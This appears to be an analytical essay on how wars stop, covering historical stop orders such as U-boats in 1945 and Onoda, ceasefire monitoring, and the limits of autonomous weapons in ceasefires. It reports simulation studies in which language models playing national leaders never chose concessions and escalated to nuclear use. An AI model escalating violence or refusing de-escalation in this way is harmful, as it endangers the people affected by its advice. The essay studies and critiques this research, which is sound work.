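If a government cannot recall its weapons and they will keep attacking whatever its enemy does, the enemy gains nothing by giving in. Schelling wrote in the chapter "The Diplomacy of Violence" that a threat works only if the victim believes he can avoid the harm by complying. The prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice".

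Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that people may find automated nuclear threats more credible because humans have less control over them. To frighten its enemy, a government might therefore choose weapons it cannot call off, and later be unable to make a believable offer to end the attacks.

### Simulated crises between language models

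Payne's own study is about the decision to yield. He had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

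They chose from 30 actions, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender and included ceasing military activity and proposing a ceasefire. One more was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

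No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of the time). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times a random "accident" in Payne's rules raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. When one side took any nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

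Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, so a model that conceded while its opponent attacked lost ground at once. A game could end through conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit, but not through a settlement. Models could propose a ceasefire but had no way to conclude one.

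The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the leader of a declining power was told that "backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally". Claude, playing that leader, later justified a nuclear threat by saying that accepting the enemy's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". This justification reflected the briefing at least as much as any disposition of Claude's. Other scenarios included warnings that hesitation meant annihilation, or that defeat would end the nation's independence.

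The count of zero also depends on Payne's definition of a concession, which excludes a return to pre-crisis positions. But an invading army that went back to where it started would have done most of what its enemy wanted. Counting those 45 choices as yielding would make the models look less stubborn, though still very stubborn.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. No humans played, so the study cannot show that people would have yielded more often under the same rules. Every game produced a winner, whereas HCSS found a clear winner in only about a fifth of real wars between states. The study is decent evidence that these models would not volunteer a concession when their instructions and the scoring both punished it. A government that wants a model's advice on ending a war should at least test the model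 in a game that two sides can agree to stop.

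## How the order to stop reaches those fighting

When someone with the authority to end a war decides to do so, the decision still has to reach every unit that would otherwise keep attacking. Someone must issue the order and transmit it, and each unit must receive it, believe it and obey it. If any of these five steps fails, the unit fights on. If each step worked for 95 units in 100, independently of the others, all five would work for about 77. Real failures are rarely independent, because one broken transmitter or one false rumour can affect many units at once.

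### Issuing a clear order

German submarines, or U-boats, received a confusing series of orders in the first week of May 1945, according to ibiblio's *New Challenge*, a history by the American codebreakers who followed German naval radio traffic. On 1 May Dönitz, the new head of state, told the crews that "the battle still goes on", and the naval command repeated this on 3 and 4 May. On the morning of 4 May two more boats left Norway to attack shipping. That afternoon Dönitz ordered all U-boats to stop attacking and return secretly to Norway.

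At 1:34 the next morning, crews in German and Danish ports were sent an urgent order to sink their boats. Eight minutes later a second order forbade it, because the surrender of northern Germany was about to take effect. Crews sank 87 boats that day anyway, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Some may have missed the second order, and others may have chosen to obey the first.

### Time for the order to travel

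In November 1918 the order to stop reached the front quickly, but it did not take effect until nearly six hours after the armistice was signed. German delegates had asked Marshal Foch, the Allied supreme commander, for an armistice, and he gave them 72 hours to answer his terms. Their leader, Matthias Erzberger, begged him to "stop the hostilities this very day", according to Today in History's *November 11, 1918 The Eleventh Hour* (2018), but Foch refused. The two sides signed at about 5:10 on the morning of 11 November and set the ceasefire for 11:00.

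A radio broadcast from the Eiffel Tower announced the armistice at 5:40, and London had the news before 6:00, according to Behind Their Lines (2017), a blog about the First World War. The blog puts the day's casualties on both sides at nearly 11,000, including at least 2,738 dead. The Western Front had recently averaged 2,250 deaths a day, according to Today in History.

The order set a time to stop but didn't tell commanders what to do until then. Some kept their men where they were, since they could walk over the same ground unopposed in a few hours, while others attacked. The American commander, General Pershing, thought the terms too lenient and supported officers who wanted to keep attacking, according to the History Learning Site. American forces suffered more than 3,500 casualties that day, and ProQuest (2018) describes German soldiers as stunned that troops were still attacking them.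 World History Encyclopedia's *The 1918 Armistice with Germany* identifies the last soldier to die as Henry Gunther, an American who charged a German machine-gun post at 10:59.

The delay did not cause all of the day's deaths. The Commonwealth's official count of 863 dead on 11 November includes men who died of earlier wounds, and others died before the delegates signed. But an order to stop attacking at once and fire only in self-defence until 11:00 would almost certainly have saved lives, and it could have gone out by the same radios and telephones.

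A fixed hour for stopping protects the units that hear the news first, which would be exposed if they stopped while their enemies had not heard yet. It gives slow messages time to arrive, but it also lets units that already know about the peace carry on fighting until then. In 1918, six hours was too short for the news to reach distant theatres. *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), a British government history article, notes that men were still fighting and dying after the deadline. In what is now Zambia, the German commander Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck learned of the armistice from a British official on 14 November.

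The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, allowed much more time. The delegates signed it on 24 December 1814, when news travelled no faster than a ship or a horse. According to the text in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, immediately after ratification both governments had to send out orders to stop fighting. Each side also had to return any ship it captured once a grace period had ended, and the length of that period depended on where the ship was captured.

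| Place of capture | Days allowed after ratification |
|---|---|
| North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and east to 36° west | 12 |
| Rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 |
| North Seas, Baltic and Mediterranean | 40 |
| Atlantic from the equator south to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 |
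| All other parts of the world | 120 |

The schedule allowed for distant captains who would go on taking ships for months because they had not heard that the war was over. Their side had to return any ship captured after a set date, even if the captain still had not heard. This worked well for property, which can be returned, but it could do nothing for sailors who died in the capture.

In June 1815, Lewis Warrington, the American captain of the USS Peacock, met a small British ship, the Nautilus, near Java, after the grace period for those waters had run out. The British captain told him that the war was over. Warrington suspected a trick, demanded that the Nautilus lower its flag, and opened fire when its captain refused, killing several people. He released the ship after seeing proof of the peace.

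The Battle of New Orleans was fought on 8 January 1815, before the Treaty of Ghent required either side to stop fighting. Under its first article, hostilities would end only once both governments had ratified it, and the United States did not do so until February. People often cite the battle as one fought because the news of peace came too late, and the National Archives also places it "after the official peace". Faster news might have persuaded the generals to wait, but it would not have obliged them to.

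### Submarines that missed the order

U-boats were hard to reach because they spent most of their time underwater, where ordinary radio signals barely penetrate. According to Stephen Roskill's official British naval history, 45 were in the Atlantic when Dönitz ordered them to stop on 4 May 1945. Hoheisel-Huxmann (2000), in *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511*, quotes Roskill's finding that many never received the order, some disregarded it and only eight obeyed at once. Hezlet, in *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II*, also gives eight, but out of 57 boats at sea. More may have obeyed, since a commander who quietly turned for home would have been hard to distinguish from one who had heard nothing.

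On 5 May U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. American ships hunted down and sank the submarine, killing its whole crew. Early on 6 May an American destroyer escort sank U-881 as it manoeuvred to attack an aircraft carrier, killing all 54 men aboard. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* says both crews more likely missed the order to stop than ignored it.

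U-2336 sank the Avondale Park and the Sneland I off the Scottish coast at about 10:40 on the night of 7 May, killing nine men. They were the last ships that a U-boat sank in the war. Dönitz had ordered U-boats to cease fire three days earlier, and a German general had signed the surrender of all German forces that morning, although it did not take effect until the following night. The Courier's *VE Day 75th anniversary* reports that the commander of U-2336 said he had never received an order to cease fire. He had an obvious reason to say so, but a report from another boat makes his claim easier to believe.

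U-2326, a boat of the same small, modern type, was in much the same waters. In U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, which also covers the May patrol, its commander reported that radio reception was almost impossible, both submerged and on the surface. Ten minutes after midnight on 10 May, he heard a Norwegian station announce that Germany had capitulated. About two hours later, a large convoy passed him. He was not sure the announcement was true, but he did not attack. He received complete instructions only on the night of 11–12 May.

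ibiblio's *The German Surrender Documents of World War II* includes the Allies' instructions for U-boats at sea. Crews had to surface and stay surfaced, radio their position and boat number uncoded, fly a large black or blue flag by day and show navigation lights by night. They also had to throw their ammunition overboard, make their torpedoes safe and follow set routes to named ports. German stations were to repeat the message every two hours.

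Repeating the order helps a great deal if reception is merely unreliable. If a submarine has a 30 per cent chance of picking up any one transmission, its chance of missing all twelve sent in a day is 0.7 to the power of twelve, or about 1.4 per cent. But this assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Repetition does not help if the aerial is broken or the submarine never comes near the surface.

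The flags and lights let Allied crews see that a U-boat had stopped fighting, but they did not always prevent an attack. U-1009 reported its position on 9 May as ordered, and a British aircraft attacked it by mistake that afternoon, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The U-boat's crew still went in to surrender. Three days later, the crew of an aircraft demanded U-2326's number, received it, and dropped a bomb anyway. The U-boat's commander had placed a black flag beside his ensign, but he had found the aircraft's signal lamp hard to read, so the airmen may have thought he was ignoring them.

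Submarines that did not report posed a different problem, because they could be hiding, out of contact or already sunk. The American codebreakers counted 74 boats in or possibly in operational areas on the day of the surrender, and concluded that 21 had probably sunk during March and April. On 27 May they still could not account for 16. According to Papers Past's *On the Seas*, a newspaper report from that month, the US Navy warned that it would attack any submarine it found submerged, and expected to keep escorting merchant ships after the surrender until it had accounted for every boat.

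### Convincing the recipients

Submarine commanders had good reason to doubt a surrender message, because the enemy could have used a false one to lure them to the surface. U-234, bound for Japan, surfaced on 10 May 1945 and picked up the news of Germany's surrender for the first time. Its captain suspected an Allied deception, so he contacted the commander of another U-boat, U-873, whom he trusted. That commander confirmed that the message was genuine, which quickly settled the matter, and U-234 later surrendered to the Americans.

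The Allies and Germany sent the final surrender instructions uncoded so that everybody could read them. General MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander for Japan, did the same when he contacted the Japanese government on 15 August. *Surrender on the Air*, an account of the radio exchange, says that an uncoded message from the US War Department had already broken a long precedent. An uncoded message reaches more people, but anyone with a transmitter could have sent it. Modern cryptography can prove who sent a message while leaving it readable to everyone.

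Japan had a harder task than Germany, because its forces were scattered from Manchuria to the Pacific islands and many were undefeated. The Allies demanded that the emperor order all his forces to stop "wherever located", as ibiblio's *Japan's Surrender* records. The night before his recorded announcement was due on the radio, a group of army officers occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording to stop it from airing. They failed to find it, and the recording was broadcast at noon on 15 August.

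Soldiers overseas had never heard the emperor's voice on the radio, and their officers had taught them not to surrender, so the government sent members of the imperial family to the main commands. According to Papers Past's *Claim That Not Enough Time Given*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that week, they were to go to the Chinese and Manchurian fronts to see that the army obeyed. Another prince went to Saigon and Singapore. A general who might have suspected that a broadcast was an American trick could hardly doubt a prince who came to his headquarters. The princes' own authority may have mattered as much as the proof that the order was real.

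The same report gives the Japanese government's estimate that the ceasefire would need six to twelve days to take full effect. Papers Past's *Typhoon Will Not Deter Mac Arthur* reports that by about 25 August, Japan had told MacArthur that its field commanders had received and understood the order everywhere except Borneo and the Sittang area of Burma, where communications had failed. *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* set out the formal order that followed through the chain of command, in which Imperial General Headquarters, acting for the emperor, told all its commanders to lay down their arms and stay where they were.

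This worked remarkably well, given that several million troops were involved, but less well for men who had lost contact with their commanders. According to a Papers Past report of 18 August, scattered fighting continued in the mountains of northern Luzon, in the Philippines, although Allied aircraft had dropped leaflets reporting the emperor's appeal. The princes could not visit small groups in the jungle, so these men had to rely on leaflets from the enemy.

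### Hiroo Onoda

In December 1944, the Japanese army sent Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, whom it had trained in intelligence and guerrilla warfare, to Lubang, a small Philippine island south-west of Manila. His superiors told him to keep fighting, forbade him to kill himself, and promised to come back for him however many years it took. American troops landed in February 1945. By the end of the war, Onoda and three other soldiers were hiding in the hills.

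They saw their first leaflet announcing the end of the war in October 1945 and dismissed it as enemy propaganda. Aircraft later dropped a surrender order in the name of General Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines. The men studied it, found the wording odd and decided it was a forgery. One of them, Yuichi Akatsu, slipped away in 1949 and surrendered the next year. The others became more careful because they thought he might lead the enemy to them.

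Search parties tried for years to reach the rest. They dropped letters and photographs from the men's families and left Japanese newspapers, which Onoda thought the Americans had doctored. In 1959 his own brother called to him through a loudspeaker and sang a song they both knew. Onoda listened from hiding and found the voice convincing until it went wrong near the end, when his brother, by his own account, was close to tears. Onoda decided the man was an impostor.

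Onoda described this reasoning in his memoir, *No Surrender* (1974). He had a strong motive to say he believed the war was still going on, because he had kept killing people for decades after it ended, and nobody can check what he was thinking. But his behaviour fits his story. He kept his rifle in working order, stayed in hiding after his last two companions died in clashes with Filipino forces, in 1954 and 1972, and came out soon after his own side ordered him to.

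In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda said he would stop only if a superior officer ordered him to. Suzuki went home with photographs, and the Japanese government traced Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi met Onoda on Lubang and read him an order ending his duties, and Onoda unloaded his rifle.

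By the usual estimate, Onoda and his companions killed about 30 Filipinos on Lubang and wounded many others, nearly all of them after Japan's surrender. They also stole food and burned crops. The dead were mostly farmers and other islanders, whom Onoda regarded as enemy agents or their helpers. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned him, so no court examined the killings. For the families on the island, these were murders that a believable message could have prevented in 1945, though newspapers often told the story as one of extraordinary loyalty.

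### Other holdouts and disobedience

Some soldiers believed that the war had ended but stayed in hiding. Sergeant Shoichi Yokoi, whom two local men found on Guam in January 1972, had known for about twenty years that the war was over but was ashamed and afraid to surrender. Teruo Nakamura, an indigenous Taiwanese man who had served in the Japanese army, was the last confirmed Japanese holdout. He lived alone on the Indonesian island of Morotai until soldiers found him in December 1974. Neither man waged a guerrilla campaign like Onoda's, so their isolation did far less harm.

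In June 1865 James Waddell, captain of the Confederate warship Shenandoah, was attacking American whaling ships in the Bering Sea when he found newspapers aboard one of them. They reported General Robert E. Lee's surrender in April, but also a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on. Waddell kept capturing whalers. This was not irrational, because Lee's surrender covered only his own army and Waddell had no order to stop. He stopped on 2 August, after a British ship's crew told him that the Confederacy had collapsed, and then sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered in November.

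Dönitz had to persuade his crews as well as inform them. On 8 May 1945 they received a message not to destroy their boats, because handing them over could save "hundreds of thousands of German lives". Two days later he called obedience the greatest sacrifice they could still make and assured them that it would not stain their honour, according to Legion Magazine. Most complied, but the commander of U-530 attacked convoys without success before and after the surrender announcement. He then took his boat to Argentina, where he expected better treatment, and arrived in July. U-977 followed in August. Its commander had stopped fighting but disobeyed the instruction to surrender to the Allies.

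The best-known story of a commander obeying the stop order concerns U-2511, one of the newest German submarines. Its commander, Adalbert Schnee, said that a few hours after receiving the order he slipped past the escorts of a British cruiser, came within 600 metres, and left without firing. In 1998 the historian Axel Niestlé argued that the cruiser could not have been in the right place. Hoheisel-Huxmann replied that the surviving evidence does not rule out the meeting, and doubted that so many crew members would have invented it together. The story may well be partly true, but it is too uncertain to show much about how commanders responded to the order.

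### What Onoda's case means for a weapon

Onoda had standing orders with no end date, kept fighting by default when he heard nothing, and accepted only orders from his own superiors as authentic. Each of these would have been less dangerous alone. A soldier who needs an authentic order before he attacks can reject suspicious leaflets without hurting anyone, but Onoda needed no new order, so he went on killing after he rejected each message.

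A designer who copied this arrangement would build a weapon that attacks until it receives one particular kind of proof. A stricter test is better at rejecting forged orders, but it also rejects genuine ones more often, and the weapon keeps attacking when that happens. Onoda's test also depended on a superior who could give the order. Taniguchi was still alive in 1974, and the Japanese government could find him. If he and Onoda's other superiors had died, the government would have had to persuade Onoda to accept some other proof.

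When U-2326's commander heard an unconfirmed report on a foreign station, he did not surrender, but he let a convoy pass while he tried to find out more. A weapon could follow a similar rule, suspending its attacks when it receives a doubtful stop order and standing down permanently only when an order is proven genuine. The enemy would try to exploit this by repeatedly sending fake stop orders. That risk may be acceptable near the end of a war, but few commanders would accept it in the middle of a battle.

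Machines differ from the people in these cases in several ways, some of which make a machine easier to stop. Shame kept Yokoi in hiding, and fear of Allied treatment sent U-530 to Argentina. A weapon has no shame or fear, and it won't come to believe that every newspaper is part of a plot. If its software works, it will stop as soon as it receives a valid order.

People can decide to stop fighting without a valid order. Akatsu gave up after four years, apparently because he had had enough. Suzuki had no authority over Onoda, but he learned by talking to him what would make him stop. A weapon cannot grow tired of the war, and nobody can persuade it to make an exception unless its designers provided for one. Most drones run out of power within hours, but mines can remain active for the 29 years that Onoda held out, and most mines have no receiver for an order to stop.

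## How ceasefires are marked and monitored

A stop order can halt the shooting, but the two armies may stay within sight of each other for years, so a ceasefire agreement has to keep them from starting again. It usually sets a starting time, a line or zone, a list of forbidden acts and a way to handle alleged violations. Soldiers use common sense for whatever it leaves out. Switching autonomous weapons off when the ceasefire begins would be simplest, but an army that distrusts its enemy will want the line guarded at night. If it uses autonomous weapons for this, someone has to write the terms of the agreement into their software.

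### The Thai–Cambodian ceasefire of December 2025

Fighting between Thailand and Cambodia over their disputed border killed more than 100 soldiers and civilians in 2025, according to Beltran (2026, *Asean monitors*). A ceasefire in July did not last, and the two defence ministers signed another on 27 December. The Thai government's *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire* contains the full text of its sixteen points.

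The ministers signed at 10:15 in the morning, and the ceasefire took effect at noon, local time. It covers all types of weapons and all areas. Both armies must keep their troops where they are, with no line drawn on a map, and a joint commission will work out later where the border runs. This allowed the shooting to stop before the two governments had settled the dispute that caused it. But the text does not list where the troops were at noon, so either side can later accuse the other of moving its troops forward.

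The agreement forbids "unprovoked firing" and any troop movement, including patrols, towards the other side's positions. Neither side may reinforce the border, send military forces into the other's airspace or build fortifications beyond its own side. The agreement has no clause on self-defence. The word "unprovoked" suggests that troops may answer a provocation, but the same point also rules out violations under any circumstances.

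The November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon explicitly preserved both countries' right of self-defence under international law. Under the terms in *Letter dated 29 November 2024* (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, 2024), sent to the UN Security Council, Israel would carry out no "offensive" operations in Lebanon, and Lebanon would prevent the armed group Hezbollah from carrying out any operations against Israel. These terms are clearer than the Thai–Cambodian wording, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular strike is defensive.

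Thailand and Cambodia assigned observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to check compliance. The White House's *Joint Declaration* (2025) records that the two prime ministers agreed in October 2025 to set up the observer team. Border coordination units from the two countries deal with incidents locally. If they can't, the defence ministers and military chiefs can contact each other directly. Nobody has the power to rule on who is right. The ceasefire text also promised the return of 18 Cambodian soldiers once the ceasefire had been "fully maintained for 72 hours", which gave Cambodia a reason to comply during that period.

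The ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia appears to be holding, though the two sides often quarrel. In late June 2026 a 13-member ASEAN team visited Thailand's Sisaket province, where officials accused Cambodian troops of laying mines and firing rockets. Cambodian officials showed observers a damaged temple and blamed Thai forces. Beltran reports that analysts worry monitors without enforcement powers may only lend weight to each side's propaganda. Hernández Solano (2026) reported in *Observadores de Asean verifican frontera tailandesa-camboyana* that observers were still checking the border in early November, a week after Cambodia publicly recommitted itself to the ceasefire.

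Cambodia's defence ministry says that Thai troops have dug trenches and put up barbed wire at An Ses since the ceasefire began, and that 1,114 civilians cannot go home, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *AOT-KH Visits An Ses Border Area to Observe Post-Ceasefire Situation* (2026). The agreement bans fortifications beyond a country's own side, but the two governments disagree about whose territory An Ses is. Without an agreed line, observers can photograph a trench but cannot determine whether it breaks the rule.

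The agreement on Lebanon had stronger oversight, with a monitoring body that the United States chaired, but it held less well. By June 2026 Israel and Lebanon had negotiated a new, conditional ceasefire, and Al-Monitor's *Israeli strikes in south Lebanon continue despite US-brokered ceasefire* (2026) describes Israeli air strikes the day after it was announced. In September Israel's foreign ministry accused Hezbollah of drone attacks and of storing weapons, while Lebanese state media reported that Israeli strikes had killed 11 people, according to Naharnet's *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement* (2026). A drone attack might justify a defensive strike, but it is much harder to argue that storing weapons does. Lebanese media were still reporting Israeli strikes on 30 November, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*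 (2026).

### Watching the line in eastern Ukraine

From 2014 to 2022 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a large civilian mission in Ukraine, and much of its work was checking ceasefires between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces in the east. Monitors drove along the front, examined craters and listened for gunfire. Safety rules kept them off unpaved roads and off all roads at night, as *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* explains, although most of the shooting happened then.

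The mission used machines to cover what its patrols missed. It began flying drones in October 2014, six months after starting work (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020). By 2021 it had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras, was testing acoustic sensors, and was recording most of the violations with its technical systems (The Global Observatory, 2021). Each method had limits. A camera can run all night but covers only one place, and people on the ground could obstruct it with lights or lasers. The mission's long-range drones could fly 160 kilometres and carried infrared sensors, but they could not stay in the air all the time. Satellite images are good for finding trenches and parked artillery, but a satellite is seldom overhead when someone fires.

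The mission counted roughly 400,000 violations in 2017 and fewer than 100,000 in 2021. Monitors counted individual explosions and bursts of fire, so one night of heavy fire could add hundreds, and a new camera could raise the count without any increase in shooting. The mission's deputy chief, Alexander Hug, once said that 95 per cent of violations took place in four districts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM reports 10% reduction in ceasefire violations*.

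Giardullo and colleagues found that people on the ground shot at or jammed the mission's drones almost twice a week, and that in 2017 Russian-speaking forces seized one at gunpoint. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM loses mini-UAV in occupied Donbas* describes a typical loss. Monitors flying a small drone south of Donetsk lost control of it, most likely because someone was jamming the link. It came down about 240 metres away in a field with mine warning signs, where they had to leave it. An army that jams monitors probably has something to hide, but the monitors can't tell from a lost signal who jammed it.

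### Who fired first

Monitors can often establish that somebody fired, but even with good equipment it is harder to establish who fired first. Suppose a microphone stands 3,000 metres from one side's gun and 1,000 metres from the other's. The farther gun fires, and four seconds later the nearer gun replies. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the first shot takes 8.7 seconds to reach the microphone. The reply arrives 6.9 seconds after the first shot was fired, so the microphone records the two shots in the wrong order.

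An analyst could work out where and when each gun fired by comparing when the sound reached several microphones with synchronised clocks. But knowing which side fired first would not establish who broke the ceasefire, because that side may have been responding to an advance that no microphone picked up.

The OSCE mission could not assign responsibility for violations, and those responsible faced few consequences. Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025), in *Presence without Power*, count the mandate among the mission's design flaws. The restraint had a purpose, because a side that was openly blamed might have barred the monitors from its territory. But it also meant that a commander who ordered shelling could expect no more than an entry in the next day's report.

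### Which provisions help a ceasefire last

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied wars between states since 1945 and found that peace lasted longer when the two sides had a demilitarised zone between them, a joint commission to settle disputes, peacekeepers, or an explicit guarantee from an outside power. Governments might accept such strong terms because they already want peace, so Fortna tried to allow for this by controlling for factors such as the cost of the war and the two countries' history of conflict.

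Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, cites her own article for the finding that demilitarised zones can reduce the risk of renewed fighting by 90 per cent. If the risk were otherwise 10 per cent a year, a zone would reduce it to 1 per cent. The exact figure is doubtful because there have been only a few dozen ceasefires of this kind, but it is plausible that the zones reduce the risk. The zone in Korea is 4 kilometres wide, and soldiers that far apart rarely shoot each other by accident. Thailand and Cambodia have joint units and observers but did not separate their troops.

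*Exploring the use of technology for remote ceasefire monitoring and verification* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes monitored ceasefires as more robust and longer lasting than unmonitored ones. But armies that intend to cheat are less likely to let monitors in, which may explain some of the difference.

Ceasefires in civil wars are far more numerous. The Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, compiled by Govinda Clayton and colleagues, includes spoken and one-sided declarations as well as signed agreements. It lists 2,202 ceasefires from 109 conflicts in 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. That is about 20 per conflict, so most of them cannot have ended the war. An army in such a war would want weapons that it can stop and restart, perhaps many times.

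### Turning the clauses into instructions

The Thai–Cambodian text gives a fair idea of what a programmer could and could not do.

| Clause | What an autonomous weapon would need | Can a programmer code it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stop at noon, local time | A clock the enemy cannot alter | Yes |
| Troops stay where they are | Its own position and both sides' positions at noon | Only if both sides record them |
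| No entry into the other's airspace | Its own position and a map its owner can update | Only where the border is agreed |
| No unprovoked firing | A way to tell who provoked whom | No |
| Civilians may return, and survey and mine-clearance teams may work | A way to tell these people from advancing troops | Not reliably |
| Coordination units deal with incidents | A record of what it detected and did | The record, but not the settlement |

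Keeping time is the easiest part. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year, so an army could set it before launch and need no outside signal. A clock that relies on satellite signals is riskier, because an enemy who can imitate them could make the weapon act as if a noon ceasefire had already begun.

Determining a weapon's position is harder, since armies routinely jam satellite navigation. A weapon can compare the ground below with stored pictures, as the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack did, but the result will sometimes be wrong by a few hundred metres. In a wide zone like Korea's, a designer can allow for that error by keeping the weapon well back from the line. If the trenches are 100 metres apart, there is no room for this margin, and a weapon that cannot reliably identify which trench is below it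 should not fire at either.

Maps change too. Israel Hayom's *Full Lebanon ceasefire agreement revealed* (2024) reports that the agreement came with a map introducing a "2024 Line" around the area closed to Hezbollah's forces, and that the main change was at a bend in the Litani river. A weapon with an outdated map would enforce the wrong boundary there. Updating the map requires a message, which is as hard to get through as any other order.

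The agreement bans movement towards the other side, but it also provides for farmers to go home, surveyors to mark the border and teams to clear mines in the strip of land the weapon would monitor. A sensor might be able to detect their movement, but a soldier at a checkpoint can also ask a farmer where he is going. A weapon that treated every approach as a provocation would attack the people the ceasefire was supposed to help.

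The self-defence clause most clearly needs judgement, because the right response depends on what the other side meant and how much force would be enough. A designer could partly avoid this problem by giving a drone no right of self-defence during a ceasefire. A soldier under fire may have to shoot back to stay alive, but a drone has no life to lose, and its owner can accept its destruction. This approach works for a drone on its own, but much less well for one guarding sleeping soldiers.

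### Two weapons that follow their rules

Suppose two countries have agreed to a ceasefire like the Thai–Cambodian one, and each has placed automatic guns along its side of a forest. The northern country programs its guns to fire on armed people who come within 200 metres, while the southern one programs its guns to fire back at anything that shoots at its troops. A lawyer could defend both instructions as responses to provocation.

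In one hypothetical case, a southern soldier walks out at night with an axe to clear branches. The northern gun has a thermal camera, and its software mistakes the axe for a rifle. Bosack, who used to help enforce the Korean armistice, warns of this mistake because North Korean soldiers do manual work in the demilitarised zone and their tools can look like small arms on camera. The northern gun fires, and a southern gun detects the flash and fires back within two seconds. Now under attack, the northern gun returns fire and alerts the guns on either side of it.

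An alarm wakes an officer on each side, and each reads his own gun's log. By then the guns may have been firing for a minute. The northern log records an armed man advancing, then incoming fire, while the southern log records unprovoked fire on a soldier, then a lawful reply. Both logs are accurate except about the axe, so each officer has evidence that the other side broke the ceasefire.

Mistakes like this would be common on a long border even if each gun were very reliable. If 500 guns each fired by mistake once in ten years, there would be about 50 incidents a year, or roughly one a week. How far each incident spreads depends on how many replies each burst of fire draws. If a burst draws 0.8 replies on average, one mistake leads to about five bursts in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At 0.95 it leads to 20. If each burst draws more than one reply, as it might when guns alert their neighbours,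 the fighting can keep growing until somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out.

A designer could let each gun return fire once and then require a person's approval before it fires again. An exchange between two guns would then end after three bursts. But both sides would need the same limit, and an army cannot easily check its enemy's software.

People have ways to stop such exchanges. On 6 January 2026, ten days into the Thai–Cambodian ceasefire, an explosion injured a Thai soldier. Cambodia reported that one of its weapons had gone off through negligence. The ceasefire held, although Bosack says the incident threatened it. A gun programmed to return fire would have fired back long before Cambodia gave its explanation.

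Two months earlier, the same ceasefire process had broken down over a mine, a much cruder autonomous weapon. It exploded in the border area in November 2025, and Thailand blamed Cambodia and suspended its obligations under the October accord the same day. Heavy fighting followed in December. It matters a great deal whether such a mine was laid before or after the ceasefire, but the explosion itself seldom shows which.

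*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to allow, sometimes to signal resolve. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also thought machines would be worse than people at noticing when an opponent was trying to de-escalate. This was only one game, and its rules determined how the machines behaved, so it is better evidence of how people expect such weapons to behave than of how they would.

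Later experiments have used real AI systems, but mostly to study strategic decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the governments of imaginary countries, and all five escalated at least some of the time. Similarly, no model ever chose a concession in Payne's games. These models chose strategy over days or weeks of imagined time, whereas a gun on a border follows a fixed rule in seconds. No published test appears to have put two armies' actual weapon software on opposite sides of a ceasefire line.

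### Sensors that only watch

Software that might mistake an axe for a rifle is much less dangerous in a monitoring camera than in a weapon, because a person can check the picture and dismiss the alert. UN peacekeepers in Cyprus have used cameras with motion sensors to watch the buffer zone, and those in Mali used radars and drones (Grand-Clément, 2022). A ceasefire in Ukraine could involve a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, and *Enabling Peace* (2026), published by GCSP, a Swiss security policy centre, argues that layers of sensors would reduce the number of human monitors needed.

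Unarmed drones can still cause trouble if the agreement does not mention them. North Korea flew drones into the South's airspace in 2022, the South sent its own in return, and the UN Command found that both had broken the 1953 armistice, which has no rules for drones. Bosack wants the two sides in any ceasefire to agree beforehand which systems may fly, where and for what purpose. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026) offers mediators options for such rules.

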